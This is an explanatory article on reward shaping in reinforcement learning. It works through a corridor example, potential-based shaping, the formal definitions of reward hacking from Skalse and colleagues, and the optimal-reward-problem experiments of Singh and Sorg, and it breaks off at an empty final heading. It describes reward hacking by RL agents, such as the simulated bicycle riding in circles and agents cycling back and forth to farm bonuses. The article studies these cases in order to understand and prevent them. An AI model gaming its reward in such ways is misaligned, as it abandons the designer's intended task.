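# Do rewards optimized for learning speed keep the designer's intended optimal policy?

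## Background: the reward that states the task and the reward that trains the agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. In the simplest case, this function also states the task, such as by giving one point for reaching the goal and nothing for anything else. Agents often learn slowly from such a reward, so designers have long added points for partial progress or exploration, and researchers have since used computers to search for the additions that make learning fastest. The agent then learns from one reward function while the designer judges it by another, so it may not end up behaving as the designer intended.

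The *true reward* is the reward function the designer uses to state the task and judge behaviour. The *training reward* is the reward the learner receives, which may or may not be the same as the true reward.

### States, policies and values

The usual model of the setting is a Markov decision process, which *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) defines in the standard way. At each step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state s′, given s and a, and the reward function assigns a number to the move. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

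The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards along its path with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and distant rewards count more as γ approaches 1. When the rewards in the sum are true rewards, G is the *true return*.

Two functions measure how good a policy is. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from starting in s and following π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s and then following π. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. There may be several optimal policies, but they share the same values, V\* and Q\*, and in every state they pick an action with the highest Q\*. Q\* satisfies a recursion called the Bellman optimality equation, in which Q\*(s, a) is the expected value of r + γ max Q\*(s′,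 a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′.

In a simple example, an agent starts at S in a corridor of three cells, S, C1 and C2, that leads to a goal, G. At S it can leave by an exit or move to C1. From C1 it can move to C2 or back to S, and from C2 it can move to G or back to C1. Leaving by the exit gives a reward of 0.6, and reaching G gives a reward of 1. Either one ends the episode (one run from start to finish). No other move gives a reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

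The exit gives its reward immediately, so its return is 0.6. The goal gives its reward on the third step, so its return from S is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The optimal policy is therefore to walk to the goal, which returns 0.21 more than the exit.

### Why the true reward can be slow to learn from

The reward in the corridor is sparse: most moves pay zero. An agent that starts with no knowledge gets no hint from those zeros about which way to go, and even after it has found the goal, the news spreads slowly. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Yuan describes, keeps an estimate of Q for each state and action and corrects it after every move:

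Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the step size. If α is 1 and all estimates start at 0, the agent's first straight walk to G changes only the estimate for the last move, from 0 to 1, because the earlier moves earned no reward and led to cells whose estimates were still 0. After a second straight walk, the estimate for going on from C1 rises to 0.9. After a third, the estimate for going on from S rises to 0.81. In a corridor a hundred cells long, the agent would need a hundred such walks to raise the estimate at S above 0.

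It may not take even one, because the exit is nearer. Suppose the agent meets the exit first and learns its value from each cell, which is 0.6 at S, 0.54 at C1 after stepping back, and 0.486 at C2. Suppose also that it uses the common "ε-greedy" method of exploration with ε = 0.1, so it picks a random action on a tenth of its steps and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Every move towards G now goes against its estimates, and it makes such a move on only one step in twenty. The chance that an episode ends at G is 1/(1 + 19 + 19² + 19³), or one in 7,240. The optimal policy has not changed, and an agent with unlimited time would find it, but this one will most likely keep taking the exit for thousands of episodes. In harder environments, finding the optimal policy can take longer than any practical amount of training. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action-Dependent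 Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that with sparse rewards an agent may never learn a workable policy.

### Shaping, and the bicycle that rode in circles

To train a rat to push a lever, B. F. Skinner found that he had to reward any movement towards the lever, since waiting for the rat to push it unprompted could take far too long. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues) traces the term "shaping" to this work. In reinforcement learning, reward shaping means adding a term F to the true reward R, so that the agent trains on R′ = R + F. The designer hopes that F will guide the agent early on and that the agent will still learn the task that R states. The definition doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn this task, because a policy can be optimal for R′ but poor for R.

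The best-known case comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It received the bonus on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and was not penalised on the way back. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes the passage in which Randløv and Alstrøm concede that their reward function rewarded this behaviour. The fault lay in the bonus, since the learning algorithm had found a good policy for the training reward.

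In *CycleRL* (2026), the controller earns a constant reward for every time step the bicycle stays in operation, partly because this makes learning converge faster. The bicycle could collect that reward by staying upright without going anywhere. To keep the agent from settling into this "stand-still" policy, *CycleRL* gives more weight to the rewards for matching the commanded speed and heading.

Bonuses that don't encode knowledge of the task have the same weakness. An *intrinsic reward* is a learned or computed term that the designer adds to the true reward, or substitutes for it, during training. Many intrinsic rewards reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Forbes and colleagues describe the "noisy TV problem", in which such an agent stays near a source of random change, which never becomes familiar, and neglects the task's rewards. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where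 true rewards are very rare, the agent tends to seek out risky situations, a similar problem called "dancing with skulls".

### Two bonuses that change the optimum

A single bonus can introduce either of two faults into the corridor. In the first version, the designer adds 0.3 to the exit, perhaps to encourage the agent to finish its episodes. The exit is now worth 0.9 at S and the goal is still worth 0.81, so leaving at once becomes optimal. The agent collects the bonus only once, but that is enough because the bonus exceeds the 0.21 by which the goal was ahead.

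In the second version the exit pays its old 0.6, and the agent receives 0.5 every time it enters C1. This looks like sensible guidance, since C1 is on the way to the goal. But an agent that walks from S to C1, steps back and walks in again collects 0.5 on every second move, for a return of

0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 0.5/0.19 ≈ 2.63.

Entering C1 once and continuing to the goal returns 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31. Walking back and forth returns about twice as much, but its true return is zero.

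The optimal action values under each reward show how far the damage spreads:

| Move | True reward | With 0.3 on the exit | With 0.5 per entry into C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: take the exit | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| S: walk to C1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.63 |
| C1: step back to S | 0.73 | 0.81 | 2.37 |
| C1: go on to C2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.37 |
| C2: step back to C1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.63 |
| C2: go on to G | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

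The exit bonus makes the wrong action optimal only at S. An agent placed at C1 would still do best to head for the goal. With the bonus on C1, an agent at C2, one move from the goal, does best to turn back. At C1 the two directions are equally good, because each returns the agent to C1 two moves later.

Let b be the bonus on C1. Going back and forth returns b/(1 − γ²), and entering once before going on to the goal returns b + γ². The two are equal when b = 1 − γ², which is 0.19 at γ = 0.9. The goal remains optimal if b is below this threshold. The threshold falls quickly as the agent becomes more far-sighted. At γ = 0.99 it is about 0.02, so a bonus of a fiftieth of the goal's reward is enough to make the agent go back and forth instead of going to the goal.

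Smaller bonuses can help. Any b above 0.114 makes walking into C1 and back worth more than leaving at once, because b plus 0.81 × 0.6 then exceeds 0.6. Between 0.114 and 0.19, the bonus therefore draws the agent away from the exit while the goal remains the best policy. With b at 0.15, the ε-greedy agent that had learned only about the exit reaches G in about one episode in 21, even if it always breaks the tie at C1 by stepping back, assuming no limit on episode length. Without the bonus, it reached G in one episode in 7,240. Gains like this make shaping attractive, but a designer who does not already know the corridor cannot tell where the safe range ends.

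Without discounting, there may be no safe range. In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction gets a bonus of 3. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip adds 1, and enough round trips add up to more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal.

Harutyunyan and colleagues ran a small version of the bicycle problem to see this happen during learning. Their agent starts in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid and is rewarded only for reaching the goal in the bottom right corner. As advice, they gave it a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. With γ = 0.99, stepping right and left forever earns about 50 in discounted bonuses, while a direct route to the goal earns a little over 30, so only a large reward at the goal could make up the difference. Over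 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with this bonus found a cycle that kept earning bonuses, and it got worse at reaching the goal as training brought it closer to the optimum of its training reward. Early results can therefore mislead anyone judging a bonus.

A changed optimum sometimes loses less true return. The same researchers tried a similar bonus on cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. The bonus rewarded pushing towards the side on which the pole leans. The agent did much better than in the earlier case, because the task is to keep going for as long as possible and an endless cycle does that. The optimum had still changed, because holding the pole perfectly upright is optimal for the true reward but earns none of the bonus. How much true return a designer loses depends on what the new optimal policy does in the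 task, as well as on the form of the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that are not potential-based. A bonus is potential-based if each state can be assigned a number, called its potential, so that the bonus for a move equals the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one.

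### The inner loop and the outer loop

Randløv and Alstrøm saw the circles and could change their reward by hand. When a computer does this work, training has two levels. In the *inner loop*, the learner improves its policy on the training reward. In the *outer loop*, a search procedure changes the training reward according to how much true return the learner then collects. The *budget* is the amount of training the learner gets before the outer loop scores it.

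In the corridor, the outer loop might vary the bonus on C1 and give each candidate a budget of 1,000 episodes, always starting from the ε-greedy agent that has learned only about the exit. With no bonus, the agent has about a 13% chance of reaching G at all in that time, so it will most likely end up taking the exit and scoring 0.6. With a bonus of 0.15, it should find the goal and score 0.81. With 0.5, it will walk back and forth and score 0. The outer loop keeps 0.15, which happens to leave the goal optimal, but the search uses only the score of one learner after one budget and never compares the optimal policies of the two rewards. A score of 0.6 could come from an agent with no bonus that has not yet found the goal, or from an agent whose 0.3 bonus on the exit has made leaving optimal. More training could lead the first agent to the goal but would only strengthen the second agent's preference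 for the exit.

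## What it can mean to preserve the intended optimal policy

At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.15 for entering C1 leaves the walk to the goal optimal. At γ = 0.99, the same bonus makes the agent go back and forth. Whether it "preserves" the optimal policy depends on what the word has to cover, and researchers use it for at least five properties:

- *Same ordering*: in a given environment, all policies rank in the same order under the training reward as under the true reward.
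- *Same optimum everywhere*: the two rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are.
- *Same optimum here*: the two rewards have the same optimal policies in the one environment where the agent trains.
- *Recovery in the limit*: with enough training, the learner reaches a truly optimal policy or comes as close to one as the designer likes.
- *Good final policy*: the policy that the learner has when training stops collects a high true return.

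*Policy invariance* means having exactly the same optimal policies, so it can refer to one environment or to all of them.

### One environment or every environment

Having the same optimum everywhere implies having it in the training environment. The converse fails. Suppose the designer adds 0.1 to the exit in the original corridor. The exit is then worth 0.7 and the goal 0.81, so walking to the goal stays optimal. Now suppose the corridor gets longer while the rewards, the bonus and the discount factor of 0.9 stay as they are:

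| Moves from S to G | Return from the goal | Exit, true reward | Exit, with bonus | Truly best from S | Best from S in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.810 | 0.6 | 0.7 | goal | goal |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.6 | 0.7 | goal | goal |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.6 | 0.7 | goal | exit |
| 6 | 0.590 | 0.6 | 0.7 | exit | exit |

With two extra steps, going to the goal is still optimal under the intended reward (0.656 against 0.6 for exiting), but adding the bonus makes exiting optimal. At six moves, exiting is optimal under both rewards. The optimal policy may therefore differ between environments, as long as both rewards have the same optimal policy in each environment.

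Changing the discount factor, like lengthening the corridor, can make the exit bonus change the optimal policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines optimality-preserving changes to a reward relative to both a transition function and a discount factor. In the original corridor with γ = 0.8, the goal returns 0.64, which is more than the exit returns without its bonus but less than it returns with the bonus.

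A smaller bonus of 0.05 would be harmless in all four corridors, but not if the floor is slippery. If each attempted step along the original corridor fails half the time and leaves the agent where it was, the goal returns about 0.609 and the exit with its bonus returns 0.65. However small the bonus is, some amount of slipping makes it larger than the goal's lead over the exit without the bonus.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, study how much a designer has to know to escape this problem. They start from a map of the possible moves in the environment. They say an added term preserves optimality if it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for every true reward and for all transition probabilities that the map allows. Ng, Harada and Russell had shown that only potential-based terms preserve optimality in this way when the designer knows nothing about the dynamics.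 Jenner and colleagues prove that this often remains true when the designer knows a good deal, for instance that the environment is a grid in which the agent can't jump between distant squares, but not where the walls are or how noisy the moves are. Their proof assumes that if the map gives a state two possible next states, the agent could have different actions that lead to them.

A useful intermediate standard is to preserve the optimal policy across a set of environments, rather than in only one or in all of them. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a learned reward as "disentangled" with respect to a true reward and a set of dynamics if both rewards have the same optimal policy under all the dynamics in the set. The exit bonus of 0.1 meets this standard for the corridors of three and four moves, but not if the set also includes the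 corridor of five.

### The ranking of the other policies

A training reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward also has the same optimal policies here, but preserving the whole ordering is a much stronger property than preserving the optimum. Suppose an agent in the original corridor, with 0.1 added on the exit, always walks to C1 and there tosses a coin to decide whether to step back or go on to C2 and G. Its return is 0.405/0.595, or about 0.68, under either reward, since it never uses the exit. That is better than leaving at once under the true reward (0.6) but worse under the training reward (0.7). The best policy is the same under both rewards, but a learner that has not found it yet could switch from tossing the coin to leaving at once, which would raise its training return and lower its true return.

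Two rewards can also order policies the same way in one environment but have different optimal policies in another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of reward changes that can cause this, called S′-redistribution. These changes keep the expected reward of every action the same under the given transition probabilities, so every policy keeps its return. They include any change to the reward for an impossible move. In the corridor, a designer could add 5 for jumping from C2 straight back to S without changing any policy's return. If someone later built a slide from C2 to S, an agent that kept looping through it would get a training return of about 15 and a true return of zero.

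The best-known formal definition of a safe training reward concerns the ordering. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use "proxy" for a reward that an agent optimizes in place of the true one. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the other. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

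J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and the true reward are *unhackable* on a set of policies if moving from one policy in the set to another with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return.

Whether two rewards are hackable depends on the set of policies considered. Among policies that never randomize, an agent starting from S can wander forever for a true return of 0, leave for 0.6, or reach the goal for 0.81. The bonus only changes the return for leaving, from 0.6 to 0.7. The ranking stays the same, so the two rewards are unhackable on this set. Adding the coin-tossing policy to the set makes them hackable.

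Skalse and colleagues prove that something similar happens in every finite environment. If two rewards are unhackable on the set of all stationary policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state), then either they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The reasoning is easiest to follow for an agent that may choose between two plans at random before it starts. In the corridor, the plans could be walking to the goal, which is best under both rewards, and wandering forever, which is worst under both. Leaving is worth as much as choosing the goal with probability 0.74, and wandering otherwise, under the true reward, but the matching probability is 0.86 under the training reward. Choosing the goal with probability 0.8 is therefore better than leaving under the true reward and worse under the training reward. Ruling out such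 reversals requires every policy to have the same matching probability under both rewards, which makes the two orderings identical. The theorem still applies if the designer considers only policies close to the optimum, or only nearly deterministic ones.

Unhackability on a smaller set of policies doesn't guarantee that the proxy and the true reward have the same optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, but the proxy gives reward only for the attic and the bedroom. The two rewards never rank a pair of cleaning plans in opposite orders, so they are unhackable. A robot that skips only the kitchen is optimal under the proxy, but its true return is 2 out of a possible 3. The definition allows this because the proxy may give the same value to two policies that differ under the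 true reward.

The researchers acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts every reversal, including those between strange policies no learner would find, and hackable rewards need not lead to hacking in practice. They suggest, as one remedy, ignoring reversals that lower the true return by less than some set amount. This makes a large difference for the exit bonus, which the agent can collect only once. Its training return therefore exceeds its true return by at most 0.1, so optimizing the training reward can reduce the true return by at most 0.1 in a corridor of any length. In the corridor of five moves, the loss is 0.056. The agent can collect the bonus of 0.5 on C1 without any such limit, and there it loses all of the true return.

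*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024). Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the proxy's optimal policy earns less true return than the reference policy does. If the reference is the ε-greedy agent that knows only about the exit, it earns about 0.59 on average. In the corridor of five moves, an agent trained with the exit bonus earns 0.6, so the proxy is not hackable in this sense even though it has the wrong optimal policy.

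### The limit of training and the end of training

Unlike the properties discussed so far, recovery in the limit depends on the learner as well as the rewards and the environment. If the training reward has the same optimum as the intended reward, recovery follows here when the learner eventually finds the best policy for its training reward. Q-learning finds that policy in a small environment if it keeps trying every action and reduces its step size suitably. Recovery can also happen when the optimum changes temporarily. For example, a designer might put a reward of 0.3 on the exit for the first 500 episodes and then remove it. Leaving is optimal under the training reward during those episodes, but a learner that keeps exploring can later find its way to the goal.

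Recovery can be exact or approximate. It is approximate when the policy's true return is within some tolerance of the best possible return. A small tolerance can allow a large difference in behaviour. In the five-move corridor, leaving at once earns a return within 0.06 of optimal, so an agent that never goes near the goal would meet a tolerance of that size.

None of the first four properties guarantees a good final policy, because training may stop before the learner gets near the optimum. A good final policy doesn't imply any of them either. In the cart-pole experiment of Harutyunyan and colleagues, for example, the agent did well with a bonus that changed the optimum.

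### Five classes of guarantee

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sorts methods by the strongest guarantee that their supporting evidence establishes. The review is a single-author preprint from August 2026, and its five classes are Bahrpeyma's own. They line up only roughly with the properties above:

| Class | What the evidence establishes | Closest property |
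|---|---|---|
| G1 | The optimum stays exactly the same under stated assumptions | Same optimum, here or everywhere |
| G2 | The exact optimum returns in the limit | Exact recovery in the limit |
| G3 | Another formal result, such as an approximate, local or special-case one | Approximate recovery, among others |
| G4 | No such proof, but the method selects or adjusts its reward by measured performance | Aims at a good final policy |
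| G5 | Neither a proof nor selection by performance; the support is mainly experimental | None |

Results in the first class differ in strength. Under the theorem that Bahrpeyma cites, potentials that change during training leave the ordering of policies unchanged. The result for the action-dependent method of Forbes and colleagues covers only the set of optimal policies and assumes that training settles on stable policies. A G1 label applies to the form of the reward, so it does not show that a neural network trained on that reward, often with stored experience from earlier in training, will converge to the optimum.

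Methods in which an outer loop learns the bonus from the true return mostly fall into G4. Bahrpeyma counts 21 methods that revise an added reward during training. Six of them select or revise that reward based on measured performance, of which five are in G4, one is in G3, and none is in G1. Bahrpeyma chose the methods as representative examples and did not search the literature systematically, so the absence of G1 methods may partly reflect that choice. In theory, a method could select its reward by performance and still be in G1, since an outer loop could search among potentials only.

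The classes rank what has been proved, so a higher class does not necessarily mean a better agent. For example, a potential-based bonus is in G1 even if it guides the agent away from the goal.

### An incomplete true reward and an unreachable optimum

All five properties use the true reward as the standard, which is only what the designer wrote down. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot wants the whole house clean but writes a true reward that covers only the attic and the bedroom. A training reward that preserves the optimum exactly also preserves this mistake, because skipping the kitchen remains optimal. Skalse and colleagues make a broader point about using a reward for a narrow task in place of a person's wider values. Their theorem implies that the two are hackable unless they rank all policies identically. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from such a strict definition,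 but they recommend checking a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

When limits on memory, planning depth, state representation or training time keep a learner from reaching the optimal policy, the policy it ends up with can matter more than the optimal one. Training on the true reward keeps the same ordering of policies and the same optimum everywhere. But the ε-greedy agent that knows only about the exit will most likely still be taking it after 1,000 episodes, whereas a bonus of 0.15 on C1 should lead it to the goal. A designer who has 1,000 episodes and will use the agent only in this corridor does better with the bonus, even though it would change the optimal policy at γ = 0.99.

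## Why a limited learner can do better with a reward that is not the true one

Choosing a bonus by what the learner achieves in 1,000 episodes is one case of a more general problem. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, called it the *optimal reward problem*. The task is to choose from a set of reward functions the one that leads the learner to the highest expected return under the true reward. In their view, evolution made play and exploration rewarding to animals because these activities helped their ancestors reproduce. A person building a *bounded learner*, one whose limits keep it from reaching the optimum, faces the same problem.

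### Two nested searches

The problem has an outer and an inner loop:

Outer loop: r\* = arg max E[U(h)] over r ∈ 𝓡, where h ∼ ⟨L(r), M⟩ and M ∼ P

Inner loop: L(r) seeks arg max J(π; r) over policies π

Here r is a reward function from the candidate set 𝓡. L is the learner, including its algorithm and all its settings, and L(r) is that learner trained with reward r. M is an environment drawn at random from the distribution P. The pair ⟨L(r), M⟩ stands for the learner's whole life in that environment, and h is the record of what it observes and does there. U(h) is the true return of h, and E is the average over environments and chance events. J(π; r) is the expected return of policy π under reward r. In the experiments with food below, U is the undiscounted total of what the agent eats, although the agent uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

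The inner loop only "seeks" the maximum. A learner without limits would reach it, so the outer loop could do no better than to use the true reward. A bounded learner stops short of the maximum, at a point that depends on the reward r.

U also covers the agent's whole lifetime, including the mistakes it makes while learning. Later versions of the problem often leave this out. For example, *MLREF* (2026), which is about reward design with large language models, keeps the two levels but scores the policy that training produces.

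If 𝓡 contains the true reward, a learner trained on r\* gets at least as much expected true return as it would if trained on the true reward. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that this guarantee needs almost no assumptions about the learner. But it covers only the learner's average score and does not cover which policies are optimal for r\*. A real search tries only some candidates and estimates their scores from a limited number of runs, so it finds r\* only approximately.

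### Six agents and their ordering

To study when r\* does strictly better than the true reward, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) compared six agents in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. The agents differ in their training reward and in how freely the designer can choose everything else, such as the learning rate or the planning depth.

| Training reward | Settings the designer already favours | Best settings the designer can afford | Best settings without any limits |
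|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | A | B | C |
| Best reward in the set | D | E | F |

Moving right or down in the table never lowers the expected true return, because the designer then chooses from a larger set that contains the previous choice. Therefore A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F and B ≤ E. These inequalities do not rank B against D, so they do not determine whether a designer gains more from better settings or from a better reward.

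E is the best agent the designer can build. Using such an agent as the standard goes back to Russell and Subramanian (1995), who judged an agent against the other programs its machine could run in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that in many environments E is strictly better than B, so that a different reward recovers some of the performance lost to the agent's limits. Finding the best settings within those limits is intractable, so their experiments compare A with an approximation of D.

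They also conjectured that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a different reward. In their paper, this is a claim about E and F, but their reason, that an unbounded agent can already maximize the true return when it receives the true reward, fits C and F. Sorg later stated the claim for that pair. The unlimited set of agents contains every possible rule for turning past observations into actions, including the best one, and no reward can improve on that. So the wider the range of agents a designer can build, the less there is to gain from a different reward.

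### A planner that cannot see far enough

Sorg and colleagues' first experiment varies a single limit, the planning depth. A simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid whose three rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The true reward is 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise, and the designer wants the highest average reward per step.

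The bird sees the whole state, including the worm. It learns the transition probabilities by counting and then plans d steps ahead:

Q(s, a, d) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′, d − 1)], with Q(s, a, 0) = 0

T̂ is the estimated transition probability, and the sum is over next states s′. If the worm is more than d steps away, every action has value 0 under the true reward, so the bird moves at random. In the worst case, it has to plan eight steps ahead to find any reward.

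The candidate training rewards combine eating with a recency bonus:

r = β₁e + β₂(1 − 1/c)

The term e is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took this action in this state. The recency term is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago, 0.9 after ten steps and 0.99 after a hundred. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, r is the true reward.

For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched separately for the weights that gave the most true reward over 10,000 steps. They then tested these weights and the true reward for 200,000 steps, averaging over 200 trials. The learned reward did at least as well as the true reward at every depth. At depth 0 the bird does no planning, so it moves randomly with either reward. From depth 8 on, the true reward already leads to optimal behaviour, and they found nothing better. At the depths in between,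 the learned reward did much better, and at some of them the bird using it matched or beat a bird that planned two steps further with the true reward.

A bonus for neglected actions helps here because a shallow planner can find it from anywhere. When the worm is out of range, the bonus leads the bird out of the corridor it has just visited and into one it has not visited for a while. Once the worm is within d steps, the planner also counts the reward for eating. The test used the same learner and environment as the runs that selected the weights, but it lasted twenty times as long, so the gain is not just an effect of short runs.

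### A planner with the wrong model

In the second experiment, the bird has no limit on how far ahead it can plan, but it can see the worm only when standing on it. It also treats each observation as the complete state, so it does not keep track of which corridors it has already checked. The candidate rewards are the same as before.

| Agent | β₁ | β₂ | True reward per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
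| Random moves | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 167 |
| True reward as training reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Best learned reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded agent | – | – | 0.1153 | 9 |

The unbounded agent remembers which corridors it has searched since its last meal and uses that to plan. With the learned reward, the limited bird reaches about 65% of that agent's score, although the bird's model is no better than before.

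With the true reward, the bird does far worse than one that moves at random. It eats one or two worms in 200,000 steps and then gets stuck. Its model records that food once turned up at the end of a certain corridor and predicts none anywhere else, so the bird keeps going back there. But a new worm never appears where the bird has just eaten, so it will not find one there until it has eaten somewhere else. Each failed visit lowers the estimated chance of food, but an estimate based on counts never reaches zero, so the bird keeps returning. Singh and colleagues report the same pattern for lifetimes of 10,000 steps: 1.09 worms with the true reward, 60.5 with random moves and 408.7 with the learned reward.

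The recency bonus breaks this loop because its value drops each time the bird repeats an action, so the bird visits the corridors systematically. The weight on recency is almost seven times the weight on eating because it must outweigh the model's false predictions of food nearby. The weight on eating still has to be positive, or the bird would have no reason to eat a worm it had found.

Most exploration bonuses fade once the agent has gathered enough experience. This one has to stay because the worm keeps moving and the bird never acquires a memory of where it has looked. If the designer gradually reduced the bonus to zero, the bird would again follow its model back to places it has just found empty. Sorg and colleagues conclude that for some limited agents, the best behaviour is to keep exploring and never converge.

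A potential-based bonus could not have this effect. It leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any transition probabilities, including those in the bird's mistaken model. The bird computes the optimal policy of that model at every step, so it would stay stuck.

### A reward for opening boxes

The learner can also fall short because it has too little time to learn. Singh and colleagues placed a Q-learning agent on a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes, each in a different corner. The corners vary between environments but stay fixed during the agent's lifetime. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent can eat only during that step. After that the food escapes, and the open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. The designer counts only the food eaten.

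The search covered 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a value to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. In one condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes contained food only in the second half. For comparison, the researchers also found the best version of the true reward, which has one value for having just eaten and a lower value otherwise.

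| Situation | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best version of true reward | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best version of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
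| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward is higher for opening a box without eating than for staying hungry without opening one. It is also higher for a meal eaten while both boxes are open. Averaged over 200 environments, agents with this reward ate more than agents with the best version of the true reward. They ran back and forth between the boxes, whereas the others mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Running is usually better because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the average trip to the other box is shorter. When food came only in the second half, agents with the best reward practised on empty boxes for 10,000 steps and were ready when it arrived.

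Part of the optimized reward's advantage over a plain reward of "something for food, zero otherwise" comes from a small penalty for being hungry, which makes untried actions look better than familiar ones. This speeds up exploration without changing what the agent should ultimately do, and it is unrelated to the boxes. The best version of the true reward already includes this penalty, so it is the fairer comparison. The search also found rewards that made agents keep both boxes open even more often, but the outer loop rejected them because it selected for food eaten and these agents ate less.

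### The argument for unrestricted rewards

These results support a general case for choosing the reward by true return alone, without requiring it to keep the optimal policy.

The argument assumes that the designer cares about the true return the agent will actually collect. Singh and colleagues argue that this return usually depends more on how efficiently the agent learns than on the policy it would eventually reach. A designer who plans to train the agent further, or to use it elsewhere, has reason to care about the eventual policy too.

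The next premise is that practical learners are limited. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) lists limits on computation, representation and data, and at least one of these probably applies in any large task.

Sorg concedes that an agent that is bad at maximizing the true return will generally be bad at maximizing other returns too. The case for a different reward therefore needs a further premise, that some reward makes the agent's limited efforts more useful for the task. The experiments show this for particular agents in small worlds. A more general result is that a reward can encode a policy. Even an agent that plans only one step ahead will follow policy π if it receives 0 for doing what π prescribes and −1 for anything else.

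In the corridor with the exit, such a reward could give −1 for every move that does not lead towards G. The agent would then go straight to the goal without learning anything about distant rewards. But it would also do so in a corridor of ten moves, where the exit is the better choice because it returns 0.6 and the goal only 0.39. Encoding the policy removes the learner's limit, but it requires someone else to solve the task first.

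The designer must also be able to find a good reward, which requires a correct measure of true return and many trial lifetimes. Testing 54,000 candidates is feasible on a small grid but not in large tasks, so later researchers turned to gradient methods. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) questions whether the designer has a correct measure. It treats the designer as limited and, like the owner of the cleaning robot, able to write down the wrong reward.

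The last premise is that preserving the optimal policy has no value if the learner will never reach it, and that requiring this can exclude the most useful rewards. The clearest example is the bird with the wrong model, which would stay stuck under every potential-based bonus. If all the premises hold, the designer should search all rewards, including those that change the optimal policy. This conclusion applies to the learner, lifetime and environments used in the search.

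### What happens when the limit changes

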